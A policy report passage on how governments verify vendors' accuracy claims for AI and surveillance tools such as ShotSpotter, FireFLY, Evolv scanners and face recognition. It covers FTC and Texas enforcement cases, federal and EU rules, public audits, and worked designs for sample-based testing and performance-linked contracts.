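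This is the best argument for renewing, but it also supports keeping better records. A city that buys partial information needs to know how many additional shootings it learns about and how police respond to them. New York police could have defended the contract more persuasively with those numbers than with the argument about officers' presence.

### What the audits changed

In New York, the audit did not stop the ShotSpotter renewal. Comptroller Brad Lander wanted any new contract to include consequences for too many false alerts, according to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*. His office refused to register the renewal on February 5, 2025, but for procedural reasons. The agreement added an optional fourth year, which city rules did not allow, and police had signed it without the legal approvals that the changed terms required. The office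 said the audit was not a factor, because the office can only check whether an agency followed the procedures.

SoundThinking replied that police had asked for the extra year and called the problem an "easily reconcilable technicality". Just thirteen days after the refusal, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The announcement describes a 90 percent accuracy requirement and an average score of 94 percent for 2024, but doesn't mention a penalty for false alerts. The comptroller had just published evidence that the contract rewarded the wrong thing, but could block it only because it included an extra year. The refusal therefore shows the limits of the comptroller's power more than the influence of the audit.

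Detroit's council renewed its ShotSpotter contract on June 30, 2026, the day the old one expired. The vote was narrow, according to *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program* (Kinchen, 2026). Police had asked for nine more months, at $2.06 million, while they considered other vendors. They told a council committee that alerts had led to hundreds of search warrants and confiscated guns in 2025, and the chief credited ShotSpotter with helping to solve crimes. But these figures don't show how many of those guns police would have found through 911 calls, and the chief gave conflicting arrest totals. With the contract about to lapse, council members had to either renew on that evidence or switch the system off.

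Phoenix had a clearer warning that it needed a better test. A 2021 Arizona State University study of FireFLY found "preliminary support" for the system and called for a more rigorous evaluation. Police had acquired a small number of sensors in 2020 and now own 291. When the council renewed on December 2, 2026, the 2021 study and the police's own response times were still the main evidence Buchanan could report. ShotSpotter's poor results elsewhere are a good reason to measure FireFLY, though they don't show that it fails, since it is a different product. Owning the sensors probably made it easier to renew, because the city was paying only for the subscription and the sensors would have been useless without it.

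### Chicago's exit and attempted return

Chicago's cancellation relied more openly on an audit, but the decision was mainly political. Mayor Johnson had campaigned on ending the contract, and did so in September 2024 despite opposition from most of the council and his own police superintendent. He also objected to concentrating surveillance and aggressive policing in Black and Latino neighborhoods, an objection that would apply even if the system were accurate.

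In 2021 the inspector general found that ShotSpotter alerts rarely produced documented evidence of a gun crime, but did not measure the system's effect on crime. The inspector general also counted 244 alerts after which officers arrested at least one person they had stopped. Johnson overstated these findings in October 2026 when he said that ShotSpotter did not lead to arrests and that all the inspector general's reports had found it ineffective.

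Johnson has also cited falling crime as evidence that the city doesn't need the sensors. Homicides fell by about 29 percent in 2025, and by about 32 percent in the neighborhoods that used to have sensors, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Homicides also fell in other US cities, including Detroit, which kept its sensors. Johnson cited a University of Chicago study to claim that police now respond faster, but the study left out responses to gunfire. Robert Vargas, who wrote the study, told the council that "a single before and after comparison cannot carry that weight", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026). He added that the predicted slower responses and additional deaths had not happened.

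The city began looking for a replacement in February 2025 and received nine bids, including one from SoundThinking. By November, staff had reviewed the proposals and sent the procurement office a recommendation. The city has not awarded a contract, and its chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, has declined to discuss the bids in detail because the process is confidential.

On October 20, 2026, Roberts announced a pilot in six districts that would let officials "independently evaluate vendors' claims", as the city should have done in 2018. But she announced it just before a hearing where council members planned to demand a contract, and many of them saw it as a delaying tactic. The pilot would have tested only one company's product. Three weeks later, Roberts said she had halted it and would test several companies' products instead.

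By then nearly 72 percent of voters in a nonbinding referendum had backed restarting gunshot detection. The ballot question described it as technology that "informs first responders when gunshots are detected", which assumes an accuracy the city never tested. On November 18 the council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, as Lum reported in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026). The vote was 43–7, according to The Chicago Focal's *Chicago City Council to Weigh Divvy Contract Extension and Gunshot Detection Pilot* (2026), which also reports that more than half of council members worry that people are dying without an alert system.

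The deadline can still allow for a test if the contract makes full payment depend on the results. In 2020 and 2021 ShotSpotter sent Chicago almost 3,000 alerts a month from 12 districts. If the six pilot districts produced half as many, the city would have a sample of 385 alerts about eight days after the sensors started running. Installing several companies' sensors on the same streets would let the city compare how each system classifies the same bangs. The city would need to repeat the test in July, when fireworks are common.

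## What proof can the law demand from vendors?

A government can demand proof before anyone uses a system, by requiring approval; during a purchase, through the contract's terms; or after a sale, by enforcing the law against deceptive claims. US regulators have relied mostly on the law against deception. It has produced orders against several sellers of AI products, but usually long after customers signed their contracts.

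### Evidence before the claim

In the United States, an advertiser must have evidence for an objective claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, explains this rule in a policy statement on advertising substantiation (FTC (1984)). A company that makes a claim without a "reasonable basis" breaks the law even if the claim is true, although the agency may then decide not to bring a case. The FTC therefore only has to show that the seller of a detector lacked good evidence of its accuracy, without proving that the detector is inaccurate.

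The amount of evidence a seller needs depends on the claim. A seller who advertises that "tests prove" something must have those tests. If the advertisement doesn't mention specific evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of producing evidence, and what experts in the field think is reasonable. Claims about a weapons scanner for schools should need much stronger evidence than claims about a photo filter.

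Only the FTC can enforce this rule. A city that believes a vendor misled it can complain to the agency or sue for breach of contract, and state attorneys general can use similar state laws. The city may never see the vendor's evidence, because the FTC asks for it privately and rarely announces an investigation before finishing it. A claim may have been on a vendor's website for years without anyone having verified it.

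### Face recognition with "zero" bias

IntelliVision, a California company, sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems. From late 2018 it advertised "zero gender or racial bias", and it told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, alleges that the company had no tests to support either claim. It had submitted algorithms to NIST, whose published results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, none of its algorithms was among the 100 with the lowest rates of failing to match two pictures of the same person.

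IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. It claimed that no photo or video could fool the system, but its tests of that claim were inadequate too.

The FTC's final order bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* reports that the order took effect in January 2025 and lasts 20 years. The FTC warned that each violation could bring a fine of up to $51,744, but the settlement did not fine the company for its past claims. Customers could have checked the company's ranking on NIST's website before the FTC acted.

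The bias claim raised a harder question, because people disagree about what bias means. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the agency's chairman, declined to define the word in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He argued that a seller who leaves it undefined must have evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal rates of false positives and false negatives.

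The same reasoning could apply to the word "accurate". If a vendor calls its gunshot detector 97 percent accurate, a police chief could reasonably take that to mean that 97 percent of its alerts are real gunfire. A log of customer complaints can't support that claim.

### Scanners that detect "all weapons"

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to stadiums, hospitals and more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised that its scanners could detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, the scanners at one school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50 percent, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*.

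A federal court approved a settlement between the FTC and Evolv on December 5, 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the terms in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the company may no longer make claims about detection, false alarms, labor costs or test results without evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

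The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. It covered contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, which were 17 to 32 months old by then. It excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had already seen how the scanners performed. But a pilot mainly reveals false alarms. When a scanner misses a knife, nobody finds out unless a student uses it or someone searches the student's bag.

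Holyoak (2024), another commissioner, supported the case but not the cancellation notice. She thought the notice in effect gave schools a new right to cancel. Without the notice, the schools would have received only a promise of more careful advertising.

Evolv (2024) said when it announced the settlement that its systems had scanned more than two billion people. That shows how widely customers use the scanners, but not how many weapons the scanners miss.

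Results from customers are mixed and incomplete. New York police tried the weapons scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in 2024. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns, CBS News reported. The police gave a false positive rate of 4.29 percent of all scans. If the scanners flagged all 12 knives, 118 of 130 alerts, or 91 percent, were false. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police did not say in their statement how long scans took or how many officers they required, so the trial can't be used to check claims about speed or labor.

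Utah's Granite School District pays $280,000 for a four-year lease on its scanners and $250,000 a year for the security staff who run them, so staff account for 78 percent of the cost over the four years. The district told KSL that the scanners were an effective deterrent and that students had brought fewer weapons since the scanners arrived. The scanners may have deterred students, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that they did.

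### An AI detector sold as 98 percent accurate

Workado sold software for detecting whether a person or an AI model wrote a text, and claimed it was more than 98 percent accurate on all kinds of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify academic writing, but Workado's customers submitted marketing material. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was about 53 percent accurate.

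The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, prohibits Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The FTC also required Workado to keep that evidence and to email customers about the settlement. The proposed version required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, a term that would help buyers of any AI product.

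The order doesn't specify a sample size or an acceptable error rate. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) points out that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing. A seller could argue that an outside consultant's check of its records is enough, and no general rule settles whether it is.

### One error in 100,000

Texas used its consumer protection law against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patient records and drafts clinical notes. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. The state's attorney general found the figure "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

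Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* notes that the state applied the law even though the buyers were hospitals rather than individual consumers, which makes the case relevant to other institutions that buy AI. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the September 2024 settlement included none, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). For five years, Pieces must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable risks. If it advertises a metric, it must either explain what the metric means or have an independent auditor substantiate it.

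Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it denied wrongdoing and believed it had stated the rate accurately. The settlement did not determine who was right, so a hospital that wanted to know how often the software made serious mistakes still had to find out for itself.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the agency canceled an order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the cancellation as the first action under the plan.

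The Rytr decision doesn't weaken the rule on evidence, because the FTC had accused Rytr of providing a tool that other people could use to deceive, not of exaggerating how well the tool worked. DiResta (2026) concludes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency has become less willing to restrict AI products but still pursues false claims about what they can do.

In August 2026, for example, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The firms had sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly targeted ads using conversations picked up by smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of resold email lists.

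In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would confirm that an AI system's mistakes are not deceptive in themselves, but that a company may break the law by misrepresenting how likely they are (FTC, 2026). The proposal mainly concerns companies that secretly adjust a model's answers for ideological reasons. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state AI laws where they conflict, and criticizes Colorado's law in particular.

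### What federal agencies must check before using AI

A buyer can refuse to buy from a vendor that provides no evidence, so it doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act. In April 2025, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies in two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Software that identifies criminal suspects could easily qualify.

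Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. It must also write an impact assessment, and someone at the agency who didn't develop the system must review it. The agency must then monitor the system's performance, train the staff who use it, and stop using it if it can't meet the requirements. Agencies had a year to comply.

M-25-21 also covers vendors that won't share their code, model or training data. The agency must then test the system from the outside, for instance by submitting its own cases and examining the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting back the results. The first method is better, because a vendor that runs the test could adjust its system or leave out bad results.

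Under M-25-22, agencies need contract terms that let them monitor and evaluate a system regularly and make it easier to take their data to another vendor. Vendors may not use an agency's nonpublic data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. A third memo, M-26-04, from December 2025, requires agencies that buy large language models to ask for documents such as a summary of the model's capabilities and limits, but discourages them from demanding its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

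An agency's chief AI officer can waive the testing requirement, or any of the other minimum practices, for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. The second ground is broad enough to cover many policing tools, so the number of waivers and the reasons for them matter as much as the rule. Small pilots are also largely exempt, which is sensible if they are temporary.

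These rules do not bind city police, who buy most of the gunshot detectors in the United States, but a city can copy the rules into its own contracts. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José, California, helped start, publishes a form for vendors to report their test data, performance measures and the conditions under which the system works badly. Vendors do not have to fill it in unless a city makes it a condition of sale.

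### What city ordinances disclose

Some US cities require police to disclose surveillance technology to the public. Oakland, California, has one of the more demanding ordinances. Police need the city council's approval before they acquire or use such technology, and must first submit a report on its purpose, cost and likely effect on civil liberties. The report must also describe other governments' experience with the technology, including any available figures on its effectiveness and any known failures. Every year afterward, police must provide information that helps residents judge whether the technology has worked.

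Under this requirement, police have to answer the right questions before they sign a contract. But a department can comply with whatever figures exist, and for a new product most of those will come from the vendor. A stricter ordinance could make approval depend on a local test.

New York City's law is weaker. Since 2020, police have had to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, explaining what it can do, who can see the data and what rules officers follow. The police don't need the council's approval, and the law doesn't require them to publish error rates. The comptroller's auditors had to calculate for themselves how many ShotSpotter alerts police had confirmed.

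### Approval before use in Europe

The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it requires companies to show that "high-risk" systems meet legal standards before selling them. In policing, these include face recognition that identifies people at a distance, tools that assess a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, and tools that judge the reliability of evidence. The list does not include gunshot detectors or software that only forecasts where crime will happen, so an EU police force could buy something like ShotSpotter or PredPol without any of these checks.

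For a high-risk system, the company must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable and sufficiently representative data, keep detailed technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The instructions for users must include the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. If police identify someone through face recognition, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt police from this rule.

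Even so, the company often checks its own compliance. For most policing uses on the list, it reviews its own records and quality controls and signs a declaration. A company selling face recognition can also choose to assess itself if it fully follows official European technical standards. If it doesn't, or if the standards don't exist yet, an outside body must examine the system. For systems intended for police, that body is a public regulator.

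Self-assessment under this law is still stricter than advertising without evidence, because the company has to create records that a regulator can inspect and faces fines if they are false or incomplete. But the regulator may not look at them until something has gone wrong, and the buyer has no independent measurement.

None of these duties has yet applied to a policing product. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for the listed uses, including policing, now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. The EU's powers over general-purpose models are separate and already in force.

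The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to prove compliance without knowing exactly what was expected. That is a fair objection to enforcing the duties in 2026, but the delay also gives vendors more time to sell systems under the old rules. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

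### Cost and trade secrets

Vendors object that testing is expensive, particularly for small companies. How expensive it is depends largely on the claim they choose to make. Workado could have measured an accuracy near 98 percent to within one percentage point with about 750 texts whose authors it knew:

n = 0.98 × 0.02 × (1.96 / 0.01)² ≈ 753

Pieces' claim is much harder to support. By the rule of three, showing that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding none. The table assumes that a clinician needs five minutes to check each summary.

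| Claimed rate of severe errors | Error-free summaries needed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 |

The last row represents about twelve years of full-time work. A company that can't afford that can instead advertise a rate below one in 1,000, which costs a hundredth as much to support. The FTC already takes the cost of evidence into account, but it should be less lenient with claims that patients' safety depends on than with most others.

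If one laboratory tests a product for every buyer, as NIST does for face recognition, the vendor doesn't have to repeat the full test for each city. Each city still needs a smaller check under local conditions. The cost of entering a shared test could keep out small vendors with good products, so there is a case for public funding.

Buyers rarely need to see a system's code to measure its errors, which weakens vendors' further argument that testing would expose trade secrets. NIST tests software whose code it can't read, and federal agencies can test systems from outside by submitting test cases. In Europe, regulators must keep what they learn confidential and can demand source code only when other ways of checking aren't enough. However, outside tests may not reveal why a system fails or whether its maker trained it on the test cases.

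Secrecy is easier to justify when test results would help someone evade the system. A list of the knives a school scanner misses, for example, would help a student bring one in. The vendor could give that list to the school in confidence and publish only the overall share of weapons missed, the types of weapon tested and the sensitivity setting.

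## Who should do the checking, and what does it take?

The bodies most independent of a purchase are rarely the best at measuring a system's errors. Audit offices have legal powers but mostly examine procedures, while universities and laboratories can measure errors but need someone else to give them access. A city can combine those powers and skills fairly cheaply. Testing one month of New York's ShotSpotter alerts would cost roughly $76,000, about a third of one percent of the $22 million that the 2021 renewal added to the contract.

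### Five kinds of checker

A technical office inside the buying agency is the fastest option. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, runs a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' AI models. Its staff test leading models repeatedly, partly to see whether a new version justifies its often much higher price, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But GSA also negotiates the government's deals with these companies, so it has a stake in the results. Such an office is also hard to staff. Officials at all five agencies that GAO selected said they had limited access to experts such as data scientists. Staff buying software for veterans' benefits decisions struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor.

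Audit offices are more independent but slower. GAO took 18 months to review 13 AI purchases. The New York City Comptroller's auditors gave police a first draft of their ShotSpotter audit, redid their analysis of response times, and published the audit almost seven months after sharing that draft. An audit office can work faster if it doesn't collect new measurements. On May 31, 2024, Minneapolis council members asked for a review of ways to evaluate ShotSpotter. They received the Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024), which compares the experience of six cities, 52 days later.

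National laboratories are the best at measurement, but they need a separate test for each kind of product. Officials at NIST, which ranks face recognition algorithms, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist because the systems vary so much. A laboratory may also have no control over publication. The British public didn't learn of the bias that NPL had found in police face recognition software until more than a year later.

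A university can evaluate a system quickly if the city plans the study before switching the system on. Durham's one-year pilot ended in December 2023, and by March 2024 the city council had Duke University's evaluation and had voted not to extend the contract. Fayetteville's evaluators, however, couldn't directly compare the accuracy of alerts and 911 calls because the data did not show whether police had verified the gunfire that residents reported, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*.

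Private auditors can work for anyone who pays them. Edgeworth worked for SoundThinking and used only the company's data.

| Checker | Example | Independence | Access | Main skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office inside the buyer | GSA's model tests | Weak | Very good | Depends on hiring | Continuous |
| Audit office | GAO's review of purchases | Strong | Legal right to records | Procedures | 18 months |
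| National laboratory | NPL's face recognition test | Strong toward vendors | Needs the software and test data | Measurement | About two years from photographs to results |
| University | Duke's Durham evaluation | Strong if free to publish | Whatever the city provides | Statistics | One-year pilot plus about three months |
| Private auditor | Edgeworth's ShotSpotter check | Weak if the vendor pays | Whatever the client provides | Varies | Roughly yearly editions |

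### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and performance, assessed nine algorithms that public bodies were using and found that six did not meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The six included the police's Crime Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when crime is likely, and software that checks the quality of passport photographs.

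The auditors chose systems that have a large effect on people and that they thought were most likely to be misused, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are faulty. The court's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), warns against drawing general conclusions from the nine.

The auditors had written their own list of requirements a year earlier, because the government had none. The list covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and includes ethical questions in all four areas. The auditors used documents and interviews to rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then judged whether the remaining risk was low, medium or high. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one important item.

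The auditors assessed whether organizations had their algorithms under control, not how often the algorithms were wrong, so an algorithm could fail without ever making a wrong decision. Three of the six failures were mainly due to poor IT management. For example, the organizations couldn't show that only authorized employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The three algorithms that passed were technically simple. Two exchange data between agencies, and the third follows a decision tree to help judge whether people are medically fit to drive.

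Audits like this can find problems that an accuracy test would miss. The agency responsible for identity documents had outsourced its passport photo software under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. It didn't know which variables the software used and couldn't check whether it still worked as intended. The police had not checked their system for bias and had collected data on nationality that the model didn't use. The auditors also found that organizations processing large volumes of data often assumed an algorithm was working because they saw no error messages. SoundThinking makes a similar mistake when it counts an alert as correct because no customer complained.

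The justice minister defended the police system in a written answer to members of parliament, *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (Tweede Kamer, 2022). She pointed out that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards fully effective, and wrote that police had taken most of the other measures but not recorded them well enough. She also argued that any bias in police patrols would have a limited effect because the crime data came mainly from residents' reports. In a later answer (Tweede Kamer, 2022), she objected that the auditors had applied the general privacy law instead of the law on police data.

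Poor records are a less serious fault than missing safeguards, but an auditor can't tell an unrecorded check from one that never happened. The minister also conceded that she couldn't rule out indirect discrimination. She asked the police to check for bias again, and the system stayed in use in the meantime. Comparing its forecasts with reported crime in different kinds of neighborhood would have been more informative than this dispute over records.

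Auditors also need to know which systems exist. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organizations reported 433 AI systems, but only 5 percent were in the public register. The organizations had not weighed the risks and opportunities of more than half the systems. The auditors also warned that organizations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

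### The US audit framework

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a framework of 31 practices for federal agencies and their auditors, covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions to ask and evidence to collect. Under performance, for instance, an agency should define metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible" and test the system against them. Experts GAO consulted also advised agencies to give outside assessors test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code.

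The framework contains no pass marks. Each agency decides how far the data or the model may change ("drift") before the agency has to act. This is sensible because a weapons scanner needs stricter limits than a tool that summarizes meetings, but it also means an agency can comply by choosing loose limits.

Agencies are far from this standard. In its review of the 13 purchases, GAO found that none of the four departments and agencies involved was systematically recording what it had learned. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling, but they did not document the problem. FEMA later kept the vendor for another year. GAO is still building its own expertise too. In its AI strategy, GAO (2026) rates its maturity as "foundational" or "developing", rather than "advanced", in all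 five areas it assessed.

### A test of one month's alerts

A city could do better than either kind of audit by measuring errors directly. New York received 940 ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023. The usual sample of 385 is larger than necessary here, because that number assumes an almost unlimited supply of cases. With only 940, the number needed for a margin of 5 percentage points is:

n = 384.16 / (1 + 383.16 / 940) ≈ 273

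This would measure precision for June only. To measure it for a whole year, the city should draw about 385 alerts from all twelve months.

The test works only if somebody can classify every alert in the sample. Police left most of the June alerts unresolved, so the city would need a panel of experts to classify the recordings blind, with perhaps 100 sounds from known sources mixed in as controls. If the experts left a tenth of the alerts unclassified, the range of possible values would widen by another 10 percentage points.

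The experts' mistakes also widen the margin. Suppose they recognize 90 percent of the control gunshots but mistake 20 percent of the fireworks for gunshots. Correcting for these errors divides the margin by 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7, so a margin of 5 points becomes about 7. Getting it back to 5 would take about 428 alerts.

Recall requires a separate record of shootings that police learned about without the detector, for example from a 911 call, a hospital or an officer on patrol. In June 2023, 89 of New York's confirmed alerts had a matching 911 call. Suppose police also knew of 11 outdoor shootings that the system had missed:

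recall = 89 / (89 + 11) = 89%

With 100 cases, the true value could plausibly be from 81 to 94 percent, so the city would need several months of data to judge performance against a 90 percent target. New York's contract formula would give 940 / (940 + 11), or 99 percent, for the same month.

### What counts as a pass?

The city should decide what counts as success before it sees the results. The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor found that cities were often vague about this. In Houston, for example, police received 5,450 alerts between December 2020 and February 2023, which led to 99 arrests and the recovery of 107 guns, and they identified 54 gunshot victims. Because nobody had agreed on a target, police and council members judged these figures differently. Police emphasized evidence, faster responses and three lives saved, while council members looked at the cost per outcome and asked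 how much police would have learned without the alerts.

A target must also allow for chance. Suppose a vendor promises 90 percent precision, and the city samples 273 of 940 alerts and its experts classify every sampled alert correctly. The margin of error is then about 3 percentage points. If the pass mark is 90 percent, a system that exactly meets the promise will fail about half the time. If the pass mark is 87 percent, that system will almost always pass, but a system whose true precision is only 87 percent will also pass about half the time. The contract should specify the pass mark and sample size so that neither side can choose them afterward.

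The city should repeat the test after every significant software update. It can reuse the same recordings, playing them to the old and new versions and checking only those on which the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 recordings, and the old version was right about 15 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time, so the city would have good reason to suspect that the update had made the system worse. ShotSpotter's human reviewers should also classify the recordings, without knowing they are being tested. The city should keep some recordings back for later tests, in case the company adjusts its software to the ones already used.

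### What the test would cost

The hours in this table are assumptions, chosen to be fairly generous.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Record control sounds | Eight people for eight hours | 64 |
| Classify recordings | 373 recordings, three experts, five minutes each | 93 |
| Match sampled alerts to police and 911 records | 273 alerts, 20 minutes each | 91 |
| Compile known shootings | 100 shootings, one hour each | 100 |
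| Design, analysis and report | One person for four weeks | 160 |
| **Total** | | **508** |

At an average of $150 an hour, the test would cost $76,200, or about an eighth of one month's fees. Even if the true cost were three times as high, it would be about 1 percent of the $22 million. Repeating the full test every quarter for three years would cost the city about 4 percent of that total.

The test also wouldn't take much time. If two officers went to each alert, New York police spent 854 hours in June 2023 on alerts they didn't confirm, which is considerably more than the whole test would take.

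### What the contract has to secure

A city can run this test only if its contract gives it the necessary data and rights. To meet a deadline, FEMA used an existing contract to buy software meant to help communities plan for disasters. Its officials told GAO that, as a result, they couldn't require the vendor to keep testing the product after the award. Chicago similarly based its ShotSpotter purchase on Louisville's contract.

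The city needs the recording behind every alert, along with the machine's classification, the reviewer's decision, the time of each and the software version. It should also get a random sample of the sounds that reviewers rejected, because some may be missed shootings. In Chicago, reviewers rejected about 59,000 of the machine's gunfire classifications a month in 2021. If just 1 percent were real gunfire, they dismissed about 590 shootings a month. Such a small share is hard to measure. If the experts checking the sample mistook 2 percent of harmless noises for gunfire, they would produce about twice as many false finds as real ones.

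The contract should give the city the right to test the system without warning, share the data with outside experts, and publish the results. These rights are much harder to get later. FEMA officials couldn't share the damage model's output with other federal and state agencies because they hadn't obtained the data rights at the start. White House guidance also says agencies should test AI on data that the vendor can't access and that resemble real use as closely as possible.

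The vendor should give notice before it changes the software, the threshold or the instructions to its reviewers, and keep the old version available for comparison. Otherwise, a city might rely for years on a test of a system that the vendor has since replaced.

Payment should depend on false alerts as well as missed shootings. Suppose a false alert takes two officers 32 minutes, at $75 an hour each. That costs the city $80. Suppose also that the city considers a missed shooting as bad as 25 false alerts, or $2,000, and deducts these amounts from the fee. For a sound that has a probability p of being gunfire, the vendor then does best by sending an alert if:

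p × 2,000 > (1 − p) × 80

This is true whenever p is above about 4 percent. The vendor would still report many doubtful sounds, as a city worried about missed victims would want, but it would no longer gain by reporting sounds that are almost certainly harmless. New York's formula rewards a vendor for reporting everything. If 60 percent of June's 940 alerts had been real and the system had missed 11 shootings, the deductions would have been about $52,000, or 9 percent of the month's fees.

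SoundThinking could reasonably object to a penalty based on whether police found evidence. It would have less reason to object to a blind panel's findings, especially if it could help choose the experts and appeal individual classifications.

Contract terms also need to be specific. The US Defense Department first funded Maven, a program that uses AI to analyze military imagery, without clear requirements, because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials told GAO that they then couldn't hold vendors accountable for the work due each week. They are now adding performance requirements before they award the next contracts.

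### Who should pay private auditors?

Many cities don't have the staff to run a test and would have to rely on a private auditor. If the vendor pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid displeasing it, since the vendor can hire someone else next year. The vendor also decides which question the auditor answers.

Having the buyer pay removes the vendor's influence but creates other problems. A police department that wants to keep a system may also prefer a favorable result. Once one city has paid for a good test, every other city can use the results for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

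A public body could instead collect fees from vendors in a common fund and use it to pay auditors that it assigns. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a similar arrangement for pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Some factories hired their own auditors as usual, while others received randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central pool and whose readings were sometimes rechecked. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. AI systems are harder to measure than factory pollution, but auditors hired by AI vendors have much the same incentive to please their clients.

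It is less clear whether governments should license auditors. Accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges must register with an oversight board, which inspects their work and can discipline them. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a similar system for AI, in which state-approved private organizations would certify models and developers of certified models would gain some legal protection if sued over harm. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but it could also shield developers whose models had been certified after a weak audit.

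The main argument for licensing auditors is that a town council can't judge their competence. The main objection is that AI auditors don't yet have agreed methods comparable to accounting rules, so a license would show that an auditor had met the formal requirements, not that its tests were sound. Licensing could also leave a few large firms in control of a field that is already short of experts. A more modest first step would be to require every published audit to disclose who paid for it, what data the auditor saw, which tests it ran and whether the vendor could edit the report.

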